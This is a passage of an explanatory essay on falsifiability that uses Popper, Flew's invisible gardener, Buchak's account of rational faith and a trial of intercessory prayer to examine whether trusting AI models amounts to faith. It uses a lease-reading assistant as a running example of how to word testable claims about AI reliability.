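# Falsifiable and Unfalsifiable Claims about AI Systems, and the Difference between Testing a Tool and Having Faith in It

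## The charge that trusting an AI model is a matter of faith

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "This kettle boils a litre of water in three minutes" is falsifiable because anyone with the kettle and a watch could find that it takes longer. "This is a good kettle" is much harder to contradict, since its owner can always reply that the kettle is good in some other respect. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) made falsifiability famous as his answer to the demarcation problem, the question of what, if anything, separates science from non-science. The idea also applies to everyday claims about artificial intelligence (AI). Many people now rely on AI to write software or summarise contracts, and some of them call it "reliable" without saying what mistakes would change their minds.

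Critics argue that people who trust an AI model, but cannot say what would show that trust to be mistaken, hold a religious kind of faith. No one person came up with this charge, and critics do not all direct it at the same people.

### Versions of the charge from 2025 and 2026

In *AI Is Not Tech, It's a Cult*, a developer's blog post of 13 October, Alwaisy (2026) proposes testing any tool by asking what it can't do. A hammer can't cut glass and a database can't think, and people can measure such limits and settle arguments about them. Alwaisy complains that AI enthusiasts answer the same question by saying the questioner is "not keeping up", and concludes that "tools don't need faith". Alwaisy uses AI every day to write code, so the criticism is of how people argue about the software.

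The evidence for this is one person's impression of a year of online debates. Alwaisy doesn't quite meet the standard either, because the post forecasts a financial "correction" for the AI companies but sets no date by which the forecast would have failed. The hammer example also leaves out reliability. A buyer who knows that a hammer can't cut glass can avoid using it for that job, but anyone who relies on a hammer also needs to know how often the head flies off while driving nails.

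A year earlier, Taggart Tech's *Faith* (2025) had made the charge against ordinary users. The essay, by a former Catholic who once considered the priesthood, describes people who answer a question with "ChatGPT says" and have more or less handed over their judgement. It says these believers explain away every error and respond to flaws in current models by pointing to future ones. But it also grants that many users, perhaps most, have a practical idea of what the technology can and cannot do. If most users are not believers, using a model a great deal is not a sign of faith, and anyone making the charge has to look at how a particular person treats errors.

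The best-known version of this charge concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which on most definitions is a machine that can match humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Its critics and many of its builders think it does not exist yet. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review, 30 October), Heaven (2025) argues that belief in AGI, like a conspiracy theory, is flexible enough to survive whatever happens. When OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, believers forecast a later date for AGI and kept believing. Heaven compares this with a group in Arizona whose members thought they were immortal. When some members died, including two of the founders, the survivors concluded that the dead must have done something wrong. "It's a religion," the sociologist Kelly Joyce told Heaven, speaking of trust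 in technology generally.

The Arizona case is much stronger than the GPT-5 case. A forecaster who sees a weak result and predicts a later date has responded to the evidence in the right direction. It would look more like faith if the forecaster couldn't name any result that would count against the idea itself.

David Krueger, an AI researcher whom Heaven interviewed, expects AGI in perhaps five years. He called the charge "completely backwards" and said that the real article of faith was the sceptics' conviction that AGI won't come. *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026) directs the charge at the leading AI companies, and *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying* (Johnson, 2026) directs it at people who warn of catastrophe. Since every side can accuse the others of faith, the accusation is not much use without a test that doesn't depend on who is speaking.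 Popper's criterion is the obvious candidate.

### Popper's criterion

In his chapter *Science* (1962), Popper traces the idea to Vienna in 1919. His friends admired the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler because they seemed to explain everything, which Popper came to see as their weakness. He gives the example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffers from repression and that the second has achieved sublimation (the turning of an impulse to a higher purpose). An Adlerian can say that both men feel inferior, and that one needs to prove he dares to commit a crime and the other that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory would fail to fit.

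Popper once described to Adler a case that did not seem to suit Adler's theory. Adler analysed it without difficulty, although he had never seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case the experience was presumably thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had counted the earlier cases as confirmations for the same poor reason as this one. A user who says that an AI assistant has been right a thousand times, but who checked none of the answers, has likewise counted cases as confirmations without testing them.

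Popper thought Einstein's theory of gravitation was different. It implied that the sun's gravity bends passing light, so that stars close to the sun in the sky should appear shifted slightly away from it. Daylight normally hides those stars, but astronomers can photograph them during a total eclipse and compare the photograph with one of the same stars taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did so in 1919 and found the shift. Popper was impressed by how risky the prediction was. If there had been no shift, the theory would have been false, and everybody before Einstein would have expected no shift. Popper admits in a footnote that this simplifies a little, because an older theory of light as particles yields about half the effect. The size of the shift therefore mattered too, and predicting a specific amount was riskier than predicting only that there would be some shift.

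Popper concluded that every good scientific theory "forbids certain things to happen". He added that people who want to test a theory must agree beforehand on which observations would refute it. For a claim about an AI system, such an agreement sets a failure condition, which is a result stated in advance that would show the claim to be false.

The criterion rests on what Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, calls an asymmetry between verification and falsification. Take the claim that an assistant never misses the termination clause in a lease. If the claim is true, the assistant will find the clause in any lease that has one. A single genuine miss therefore refutes the claim, by an inference that is valid for any subject: if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P. Finding the clause doesn't prove the claim, even after a thousand leases, because the assistant may miss it in the next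 one.

The word "genuine" matters because a conflicting observation may itself be an error. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted that in practice one such observation is never enough to disprove a claim. The missing clause, for example, might have been on a page that the scanner dropped.

The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something will eventually happen. An arrival would prove the undated claim "AGI will arrive", but no amount of waiting could refute it. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, doubts that language models contain even the beginnings of it. But when discussing the idea that they might get there, he told Heaven, "you can't prove it's not true". He was right, though his remark doesn't support the idea. An essay from INET, the Institute for New Economic Thinking, answers Silicon Valley's predictions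 with Bertrand Russell's teapot. Russell imagined someone claiming that a teapot too small for any telescope to see circles the sun, and he held that the burden of proof lies with the person who makes such a claim. By Popper's criterion, the sceptic's claim that "AGI will never arrive" is more falsifiable, because one arrival would refute it. That doesn't make it any better supported, which was Krueger's complaint. Both claims are hard to test while people disagree about what AGI is, as Heaven found they do.

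### Untestable, untested and ignored

With Popper's examples to hand, it is easier to see that the word "faith" lumps together three different situations.

Trust in an AI model can rest on a claim that no result could contradict. Popper thought psychoanalysis made claims of this kind, and "the AI is good" is another if the speaker won't say what the AI is good at. The problem is in the claim itself and can be fixed by rewording it.

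A claim can be testable even if nobody has tested it. Einstein's prediction about starlight was untested until astronomers photographed the 1919 eclipse, but it would be odd to call it religious for that reason. Similarly, a law firm might trust an AI assistant without ever comparing its output with a lawyer's own reading. The firm may be careless, or it may be reasonably relying on tests that somebody else ran. Either way, it could learn something about whether its trust is justified by spending a few days making the comparison.

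Other people see the bad results and ignore them. Popper's example was Marxism. He thought its early predictions were testable and turned out false, and that its followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. This is called an ad hoc rescue, which means changing a claim after a bad result only to save it, without adding a new way to test it. The original claim was testable, and the fault lay in how people treated it. The believers in *Faith*, who make excuses for every error, belong in this group.

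Alwaisy's question does not distinguish between these situations. Someone who can't say what an AI tool is unable to do may hold a belief that nothing could change, or may never have tried to find out. A better question is what result would make the person stop using the tool, and then whether they do stop when that result turns up. The comparison to religion partly fits people who make untestable claims or ignore results, but it is a stretch for people who just haven't tested the tool.

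Even where the comparison with faith partly holds, it is less damning than it sounds. Popper thought untestable ideas could have value, and wrote that scientific discovery is probably impossible without faith in speculative and sometimes hazy ideas. His point was that we cannot claim evidence supports an untestable idea. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, most philosophers who work on the question now think that his falsifiability criterion fails to separate science from pseudoscience. The criterion is still useful for a more modest purpose, checking whether evidence could refute a particular claim about a particular AI system.

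### What people rely on when they rely on a model

A model here is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. In ordinary programming, people write the rules. C2C Journal's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that a human-sounding chatbot made this way would need billions or trillions of if/then branches, more than anyone could write. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, gets similar flexibility from billions of weights. Developers set these by running an automatic procedure over an enormous body of text, the training data. The procedure adjusts the weights little by little so that the model gets better at predicting that text.

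Nobody wrote a rule for recognising termination clauses, and nobody can open the program and look one up. Anyone can see from a hammer's shape that it is unfit for cutting glass, but to learn how a model handles leases, somebody has to give it leases and check the answers. The leases should be new to the model, since it may have memorised the ones it trained on. Developers therefore keep some examples with known answers out of the training data, and use this held-out test data to estimate how the model will do on new material. To compare AI models, people use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

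A benchmark score usually describes a model, but a person at work depends on a deployed system, which is the model in use together with its instructions, tools, users and setting. For a lease assistant, that system includes the scanner, the instructions the supplier wrote, and the paralegal, who may read the whole answer or only its first line. So two firms can use the same model and get very different error rates.

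### One assistant, three claims

Suppose a property company uses such an assistant to read leases. One of its tasks is to find the termination clause, which sets out how either side may end the lease early. A tenant that overlooks this clause may keep paying rent on an office long after it could have left. The company's staff could express their trust in the assistant in at least three ways.

The claim that an AI assistant "is reliable" rules out no particular result. If the assistant misses a clause in a contract, the speaker can say that it is reliable on the whole, or reliable for a first look. The claim is close to the astrologer's forecast, which in Popper's account escapes refutation by being vague. It is not empty in the same way as "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow," his example of a statement that nothing could refute.

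The claim "It usually finds the termination clause" names a task and rules out a result. "Usually" must mean more than half the time, so an assistant that missed the clause in most leases would prove the speaker wrong. But an assistant that missed it in four leases out of ten would not, and no company would want to depend on that assistant. The claim also leaves open which leases it covers, so after poor results the speaker could decide that it was never about long leases, or leases in French.

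"On English commercial leases under 50 pages it misses the termination clause in fewer than 5% of documents, and we withdraw it if it does worse." The opening words set the operating conditions, meaning the inputs, users and settings for which a claim about a system is meant to hold (here only the inputs). Under those conditions, the claim rules out a miss rate of 5% or more. Because the claim is about a rate, one missed clause does not refute it, though it would refute "it never misses". How many misses in how large a sample should count against the claim is a question for statistics. Popper wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say", and by that measure a buyer learns far more from this wording than from the other two.

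The claim could still be true even if the assistant did very badly on 80-page leases or raised many false alarms. An assistant that labelled every paragraph a termination clause would never miss one, but it would be useless. A careful buyer would also ask for the false alarm rate.

The promise at the end of the sentence, "We withdraw it," commits the people in charge to act, and they will either keep their word or break it. "Fewer than 5%" is a description of the assistant, so it is true or false. The promise is there because someone could ignore bad results, however precise the description is.

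A supplier could print the sentence in a brochure before the assistant had processed a single lease, so the wording doesn't show that anyone has run the test. The claim would still be falsifiable, and a buyer with old leases and a lawyer to mark the clauses could start checking it.

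## Whether falsifiability separates science from religion

Critics who call trust in an AI model religious assume that religious people hold beliefs no evidence could contradict. The British philosopher Antony Flew argued for something close to this in a short paper of 1950. The paper opens the symposium *Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971), in which the philosophers R. M. Hare and Basil Mitchell reply to him. Half a century after writing it, Flew recalled in his introduction to a reprint, also titled *Theology & Falsification*, that Oxford discussions of God had been growing sterile. Logical positivists kept saying that talk about God had no literal meaning and their opponents kept finding this outrageous, so Flew wanted to ask believers a question instead.

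### The invisible gardener

Flew's paper begins with a parable. Two explorers come upon a jungle clearing where flowers and weeds grow. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other says there is no gardener. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer suggests the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, since even an invisible man would have a body and a smell. Nobody cries out, the wire never moves and the dogs stay quiet. The believer now says the gardener has no scent, feels no shocks and cannot be touched. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

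The believer's first claim ruled out many possible observations, and each reply ruled out fewer, until the claim ruled out nothing. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications". He didn't object to qualifying a claim in moderation. The hero of H. G. Wells's *The Invisible Man* can't be seen but is otherwise like anyone else, so the dogs would find him. Similarly, the claim that an AI assistant reads leases reliably, "except handwritten ones", is still worth making. But if the speaker keeps adding exceptions until they cover any lease the assistant got wrong, the claim no longer rules anything out, and the speaker may not notice.

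The parable rests on the argument that to assert something is to deny that it is false. To find out what people mean by a claim, we can therefore ask what they would count as evidence against it. If they would count nothing against it, they have denied nothing and so asserted nothing. This view is harsher than Popper's. He conceded that metaphysical statements could be "far from meaningless", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008).

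Flew applied the argument to the statement that God loves us as a father loves his children. In his example, a child is dying of throat cancer and God shows no obvious sign of concern. The believer explains that God's love is "not a merely human love". Flew asked what the assurance of God's love was then a guarantee against. He ended by asking the other symposium participants what would have to happen to disprove God's love or existence.

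### Hare's lunatic and Mitchell's partisan

Hare conceded that Flew's argument succeeded on its own terms, and replied with another parable. A lunatic is certain that all dons (university teachers) want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the mildest dons they can find, but he attributes each one's kindness to cunning. Nothing a don could do would count against his theory, so by Flew's test he asserts nothing. Yet he differs from people who feel safe among dons, and dons have good reason to be nervous of him. Hare said that he and those people have different "bliks", his word for outlooks that guide what people do without asserting anything testable. He thought that everyone has bliks and that it matters very much to have sane ones. He gave his trust in his car's steering as an example. He did not know that the steel joints would hold, and if he lost his confidence in steel, no number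 of safe journeys or bench tests would restore it.

Hare was right that people act on more than they have tested, but steering is a poor example. Past journeys can't guarantee the next one, as David Hume argued, but they are evidence of how often steering fails. Drivers would soon lose confidence in a make of car whose steering joints broke every week. Similarly, a person with a blik about computers, perhaps that machines don't get tired and so don't make slips, can still learn from a lawyer's count of the termination clauses that an AI assistant missed.

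Flew, in *Flew's Response to Hare*, objected that believers do mean to assert things about the universe, because otherwise their beliefs could not support the conclusions they draw from them. A man may reassure himself that his soul must be immortal because God loves his children, but if the claim about God's love asserts nothing, it gives him no reason to feel reassured. Flew compared him to someone who tries to clear an overdraft by writing the bank a cheque on the same account. The objection also applies fairly well to AI. People call an assistant reliable to justify not checking its answers, but the claim can't justify that unless it rules something out.

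Mitchell agreed with Flew that religious statements are assertions, but disagreed about how believers treat the evidence. In his parable, a partisan in an occupied country spends a night talking with a stranger, who says that he secretly commands the resistance and asks the partisan to trust him whatever happens. The partisan is deeply impressed and agrees. Afterwards people sometimes see the stranger helping the resistance, and sometimes see him in police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy. The partisan still says "He is on our side". Unlike Hare's lunatic, he admits that the sightings in police uniform count against his belief, and they trouble him, but he won't let them count decisively. He also had a reason to trust the stranger in the first place, which was the impression the man made that night.

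Mitchell thought that people could treat "God loves men" in at least three ways: as a provisional hypothesis that they will drop if experience counts against it, as an article of faith, or as an empty formula that comforts them and makes no difference to their lives. He said that a Christian has given up treating it as a provisional hypothesis and is always in danger of sliding into treating it as an empty formula. In Mitchell's parable, the partisan is sensitive to evidence, but he refuses to answer when his friends ask what the stranger would have to do to prove him wrong, so his trust has no failure condition. Mitchell didn't think anyone could say in advance how long such loyalty could last before it became silly.

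Suppose the property company's assistant has missed a run of termination clauses, and the office manager decides to keep it. A manager who says that those documents "weren't really commercial leases" is behaving like Flew's explorer. One who credits the assistant with every clause it finds, and blames the staff for every clause it misses, is closer to Hare's lunatic. One who accepts that the assistant was at fault, worries about it, and keeps it because it did so well in its first month is like Mitchell's partisan. This manager is the most sympathetic of the three, but has less excuse than the partisan, who had only one night's conversation to go on and no easy way of learning more. The manager could pay a lawyer to reread fifty leases. The stranger might also have had a secret reason for wearing the uniform, whereas the assistant has no hidden plan that would explain a missed clause.

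Many people who keep a model after bad results are unlike any of these characters. If the manager expected the assistant to miss about four clauses in a hundred, and it missed four, the manager has nothing to explain away. The same is true if the paralegals used to miss eight. Such a manager holds what Mitchell called a provisional hypothesis, and the results don't count against it. A critic would need to know what results the person expected and what the alternative was before accusing them of faith.

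### When it is rational to stop looking

Flew, Hare and Mitchell all treat faith as a way of responding to evidence people already have. The American philosopher Lara Buchak starts with the decision whether to look for evidence. *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence* (Buchak, 2017) proposes that people have faith in a claim if they will take a risk on it without first seeking more evidence, and will follow through even if some contrary evidence turns up. For example, someone with faith in a bridge steps onto it without testing it. They must also care whether the claim is true, have a positive attitude towards its being true, and have evidence that leaves room for doubt. On this account, people with faith can have sensible beliefs, because they become less confident when they meet contrary evidence, as they should, even though they still act on the claim.

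In Buchak's worked example, Mary has to choose a business partner. She is 90% confident that her old colleague Andy is honest, but he is under investigation for fraud. Choosing Andy is worth 9 units to her if he is innocent and −1 if he is guilty, while choosing Bob is worth 7 either way. Mary can pick Andy now, pick Bob, or wait for the investigators' report and pick Andy only if it clears him. The delay itself does not reduce any of these values.

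| Mary's choice | Innocent, report clears him (80%) | Guilty, report clears him (8%) | Innocent, report finds him guilty (10%) | Guilty, report finds him guilty (2%) | Value to a cautious Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy now | 9 | −1 | 9 | −1 | 7.10 |
| Bob | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |
| Wait for the report | 9 | −1 | 7 | 7 | 7.05 |

To get the last column, Buchak starts from the worst outcome of each choice and adds every possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. She assumes that Mary dislikes risk, and squaring makes uncertain gains count for less than they would in a plain average. If Mary picks Andy now, the worst outcome is −1 and she has a 90% chance of getting 10 more, which gives −1 + 0.9² × 10 = 7.1. If she waits, she has a 92% chance of getting at least 8 more than the worst outcome and an 80% chance of a further 2, which gives −1 + 0.92² × 8 + 0.8² ×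 2 = 7.05. Mary does slightly better by choosing Andy without reading the report.

This result is narrow because it depends on the report being very poor evidence. By Mary's own figures, a guilty finding would be wrong in ten cases out of twelve. It would lower her confidence in Andy only from 90% to 83%, but that is enough to make a cautious person choose Bob. The result also depends on Buchak's way of weighing risk, which is controversial. Under the standard theory, which uses plain averages, Mary would stay with Andy even after a guilty finding (7.3 against Bob's 7), so free evidence could not hurt her. Buchak's earlier paper *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* also covers the standard theory, and concludes that faith can be rational under it if collecting evidence or postponing the decision has serious drawbacks.

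None of this justifies blind trust. In *Rational Faith and Justified Belief*, Buchak explains that faith tends to be rational for people who already have a good deal of evidence: "one must first climb the ladder before kicking it away". Most new users of an AI model have hardly any of that evidence. For the property company, checking fifty old leases would take a lawyer a few days, and a bad result would be much better evidence than Mary's report.

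A company that has checked two thousand leases, by contrast, could reasonably ignore a rival supplier's horror story, or continue a year-long changeover after one bad week. Buchak thinks faith is most useful in long projects, because discouraging news is almost sure to arrive even when the project is sound. But the company should start checking again if the supplier replaces the model, since the two thousand leases were evidence about the old one.

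### When the test itself is at fault

Mary's report was weak evidence, and Popper knew that an observation that contradicts a claim may itself be mistaken. The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised the more general difficulty that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers testing Einstein's theory also relied on their telescopes and cameras. If the photographs had contradicted Einstein's theory, the astronomers would rightly have checked their equipment first. The soundness of the equipment was an auxiliary assumption, something that must hold for a test result to bear on the claim.

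The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further than Duhem. He thought that each test is a test of our whole web of beliefs, and that we could in principle give up even a piece of mathematics or logic to save a favourite theory. In *The Demarcation Problem*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci advises keeping the two ideas apart, arguing that Duhem's belongs to the debate about falsification while Quine's is a general criticism of empiricism. Duhem's is also the one that matters in an office. When an assistant seems to have missed a clause, somebody should check the scanner and the lawyer's marking.

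If people can always blame something other than the claim, it is hard to see how a claim could ever fail. In the nineteenth century, for example, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory seemed to require. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 astronomers found that planet, Neptune, near where he had calculated it would be. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

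According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper's approach can't explain why proposing an unseen planet to save a theory is sometimes acceptable and sometimes not. This criticism seems too harsh. Astronomers could look for both planets Le Verrier proposed, Neptune and Vulcan, so neither proposal was an ad hoc rescue. The Vulcan proposal would have become one if Le Verrier had responded to the failed searches by saying the planet was invisible.

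The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned this difference into a general standard. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he judged a research programme, which is a series of theories that each replace the one before. He called a programme progressive if its new theories make surprising predictions that come true, and degenerating if people invent each new theory only to fit facts they already know.

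The standard also applies to excuses about software. Suppose the supplier blames a missed clause on a bad scan. If that is right, the assistant should find the clause when somebody rescans the page, and it should have similar trouble with other bad scans. If both predictions hold, the test has revealed something about the conditions in which the assistant works. A supplier predicts nothing by blaming each miss on "an unusual lease" without saying beforehand which leases are unusual.

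### Testable astrology

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, argued that Popper's criterion counts too much as science. He was responding to a 1982 court case about teaching creationism in Arkansas schools, in which the philosopher Michael Ruse testified that creationism was not science, partly because nothing could falsify its claims. Laudan thought Ruse should have known that most philosophers of science had by then rejected or seriously questioned that criterion. In 1983, Laudan published a paper announcing the "demise" of the demarcation problem.

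Laudan complained that the falsifiability criterion counts as scientific "every crank claim which makes ascertainably false assertions". Astrology was one of Popper's standard examples of a pseudoscience, but researchers have tested astrologers' claims, and the claims have failed. The criterion therefore counts those claims as scientific, because a claim that has been refuted must be refutable. Some defenders of Popper reply that he also expected people to try hard to refute their theories and to accept the results. But Laudan's objection succeeds against what seems to have been Popper's last statement on the matter. There Popper wrote that a theory is scientific if and only if it is falsifiable, and that falsifiability concerns only the logical form of sentences.

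Laudan also recommended that we stop using words like "pseudoscience". Pigliucci considers this much too hasty. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that no single feature is common to everything we call a game, yet people use the word without trouble. Pigliucci thinks "science" works the same way, with clear cases, clear non-cases and many in between. He suggests comparing fields by how much evidence supports them and how coherent their theory is.

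Pigliucci admits that geologists can easily test the creationist claim that the earth is only a few thousand years old. He considers creationism pseudoscience because of how creationists respond to the results. They say that the dating methods are flawed, without explaining how, or that the laws of physics have changed, without evidence, or that God made the world look old to test our faith.

Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford encyclopedia's entry, also emphasizes conduct. His seven common marks of pseudoscience include leaving a theory untested when a test is possible, neglecting observations that conflict with it, and arranging a test so that it can only confirm. People can do all of these with a falsifiable claim. Hansson considers science to be at least a search for knowledge that anyone can check. By that standard, a devoted fan of an AI model can contribute a list of fifty leases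 with the misses marked, though the fan's warm feeling about the model contributes nothing. Hansson's entry also cites Tom Settle's argument that a critical attitude matters more in institutions than in individuals. For example, a credulous paralegal does less harm in a firm where somebody else audits the work.

### A trial of prayer

Some religious claims are testable too, and doctors have tested one of them. In *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*, Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006) examined whether prayers by strangers help people recover from heart bypass surgery. They randomly assigned 1,802 patients at six American hospitals to three groups. Patients in two groups knew only that strangers might or might not pray for them, and only one of these groups received prayer. Patients in the third group knew that strangers would pray for them.

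Three Christian groups prayed for the patients by first name and last initial for 14 days, starting the night before surgery. They asked for "a quick, healthy recovery and no complications". The nurses who looked for complications in the medical records did not know which study group each patient was in.

Before the trial, the investigators wrote down that they expected about 50% of the patients without prayer to suffer a complication within 30 days. They judged that a fall to 40% with prayer, and to 30% among patients who also knew about it, would be medically important. They found complications in 51% of patients without prayer, 52% of those with it, and 59% of those who knew that strangers were praying for them.

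A fall from 50% to 40% would have meant a risk ratio of 0.8. The trial's 95% confidence interval for this ratio, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.92 to 1.15. The results therefore fit poorly with a benefit as large as the one hoped for, though a small benefit or a small harm remains possible.

The other numbers are harder to interpret. The gap between 59% and 52% barely passed the threshold the investigators had set. Major events, a secondary measure, affected 18% of the patients who received prayer without knowing it and 13% of those who received none, although the paper's summary describes the groups as similar. Prayer probably didn't cause this difference, since the rate was 14% among patients who knew they were being prayed for.

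Duhem's point applies to this trial as much as to an eclipse. About 96% of the patients believed that friends, relatives or members of their congregation were praying for them anyway. So the trial compared some prayer with more prayer, and it assumed that the extra prayer would make a difference. *Prayer and healing* (Andrade and Radhakrishnan, 2009) lists many further assumptions, such as whether the number of prayers matters, or their fervour, or the character of the person praying. The trial tested only whether this amount of prayer by these groups would reduce complications. Levitsky, Hill and colleagues had already said in their paper on its design that it could not determine whether God exists or responds to prayer.

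Scientists also look for excuses when a result seems absurd. Andrade and Radhakrishnan describe an Israeli study by Leibovici of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. In 2000, Leibovici divided the old records at random into two groups, and somebody said a prayer for one of them. That group turned out to have had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Andrade and Radhakrishnan suspected that a few extreme cases had produced the difference, rather than prayer working backwards in time, and proposed dividing the same records at random several more times to see whether it came back. Their excuse is good by Lakatos's standard because anyone with the records could test it.

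J. Vincent Guss, a hospital's director of pastoral care, objected to testing prayer at all. Prayer, he told Relias Media's *Study says*, is not a medical technique that produces a particular outcome if people use it often enough. The trial doesn't contradict someone who has always thought this, because they never claimed that prayer lowers complication rates. The view would be a way to rescue a failed claim only for people who had expected the trial to succeed and changed their position when it failed. Since both groups say the same thing, you can only tell them apart if you know what they said before the trial.

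### Whether trust needs an explanation

A different complaint about AI is that its builders can't explain why it works, so relying on it is a kind of magic. Ali Rahimi, a machine-learning researcher at Google, made a version of this complaint in a 2017 talk at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. He compared the practice of machine learning to alchemy because researchers used many methods that they did not understand in theory.

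Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks (the kind of model that includes today's language models), replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He added that insisting on theory had already led researchers to neglect neural networks for over ten years, despite evidence that they worked, because nobody could prove that the training procedure would settle on a solution.

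LeCun's historical examples show that a device can work before anyone understands it, but they are all successes, so they don't show that any particular device works. Alchemists also had no sound theory, and they failed. People had good reason to trust a steam engine because they could watch it pump water out of a mine.

The philosopher Alex John London drew a similar lesson from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. London argued that carefully testing a medical AI system's accuracy should matter more than being able to explain its answers. If he is right, people can rely on a system they can't explain without taking it on faith, provided that somebody has tested it.

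*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, by the Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen, gives a reason for more caution. It divides rigour into three kinds: conceptual (clear terms), epistemic (sound scientific knowledge of how systems behave and why) and operational (reliable performance in practice). An aircraft engineer's tests confirm that a plane behaves as expected from a well-understood theory. In AI, Nguyen argues, operational rigour takes the place of understanding, so engineers depend much more heavily on their tests.

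Nguyen accepts that medicine also works with incomplete theories, but thinks deep learning (the use of large neural networks) is worse off. When a network does something surprising, researchers often can't tell whether to look for the cause in single neurons, in the training data or in the training procedure. The network may also have learned features that people have no name for. He still credits the field with some understanding, because "scaling laws" let developers predict how one overall measure of a model's error will fall as they add data and computing power.

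Nguyen gives the example of image classifiers, some of which recognise a cow much more readily on grass than on a beach. A developer who had tested such a program only on photographs of cows in fields would have seen excellent results and had no reason to expect trouble, unless they knew that it was relying on the grass. So people can reasonably trust a tool that nobody can explain, but they have less reason to trust it on inputs unlike those in the tests. The same caution applies to giving children a drug that doctors have only tried on adults.

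### What survives of the charge

Two companies could both adopt the 5% sentence about termination clauses and treat it differently. At the first, a lawyer counts the misses every quarter. When the count is bad, staff check the scans, run the leases again, and withdraw the assistant if it still does worse than the sentence allows. The second company displays the sentence in reception and tells anyone who reports a miss that they must have typed the wrong instructions. Both companies make the same falsifiable claim, but the critics' complaint is fair only to the second, so it can't be a complaint about the claim itself.

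Someone who makes a vague claim can still respond well to evidence. A programmer who says on Monday that a new model "feels good" has made an almost untestable claim. But if she stops using the model on Thursday because it keeps breaking her code, she has handled the evidence better than the company with the frame. Vague wording is still worth avoiding because it makes bad results easier to ignore.

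"Religious" may be the wrong word even for people who explain away every failure. Several of Benson's co-authors worked in hospital chaplaincy or pastoral care. They helped test prayer in a way that it could fail, defined success in advance, and published the result when prayer didn't succeed.

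## How claims about AI avoid being refuted

Before their trial of prayer, Benson's team wrote down how many complications they expected to see. People who argue about AI seldom prepare so carefully. Enthusiasts and sceptics leave much the same details out of their claims, though most are in a hurry and mean no harm. Each omission makes it easier to keep the claim after a bad result.

### Missing definitions, conditions and thresholds

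An enthusiast who says that a model "understands" contracts can explain any misreading as a slip, of the kind lawyers also make. A sceptic who says that the same model is "not really reasoning" can put each hard problem it solves down to some simpler trick. Neither has said which tasks a model would fail if it lacked understanding or reasoning. Likewise, two people can watch a model do a hundred tasks, agree about every result, and still disagree about whether it has "general intelligence".

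A prediction with a number and a date is still hard to refute if its key term is undefined. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, includes one by Will Brown that within a year "at least 5 serious players in the west" would be releasing great open models, whose weights anyone can download. Somebody who counted three could argue about which companies are serious and which models are great. In the same collection, Davidad guesses that by December 2026 "the RSI loop on algorithms will probably be closed". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the methods that produce their successors. December 2026 has arrived, and AI agents do some of that research while people do the rest, which may or may not count as a closed loop depending on how "closed" is defined.

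Other claims don't specify the conditions under which they are supposed to hold. "AI can do a junior lawyer's work" could refer to leases or to polite letters, so an enthusiast who loses the argument over leases can say the claim was about letters. Similarly, a sceptic who says "AI can't do arithmetic" can respond to a correct sum by asking for a longer one or objecting that the model used a calculator. Both may be right about some inputs, but a listener can't tell which ones.

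Claims lack a threshold just as often. "It saves our lawyers a lot of time" could mean ten minutes a week. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, predicted that domestic robots such as Optimus and Figure would be "all demo" and very little product, but in the line that the collection quotes he didn't say how many robots in how many homes would prove him wrong. Sceptics who say that AI progress "is stalling" could take a threshold from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. The past trend in that index gives an expected score for new models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend for models of its type. A sceptic who had predicted a score below the trend would have been wrong about that model, but one who had said only that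 progress "is stalling" could still maintain the claim.

### Excuses after a bad result

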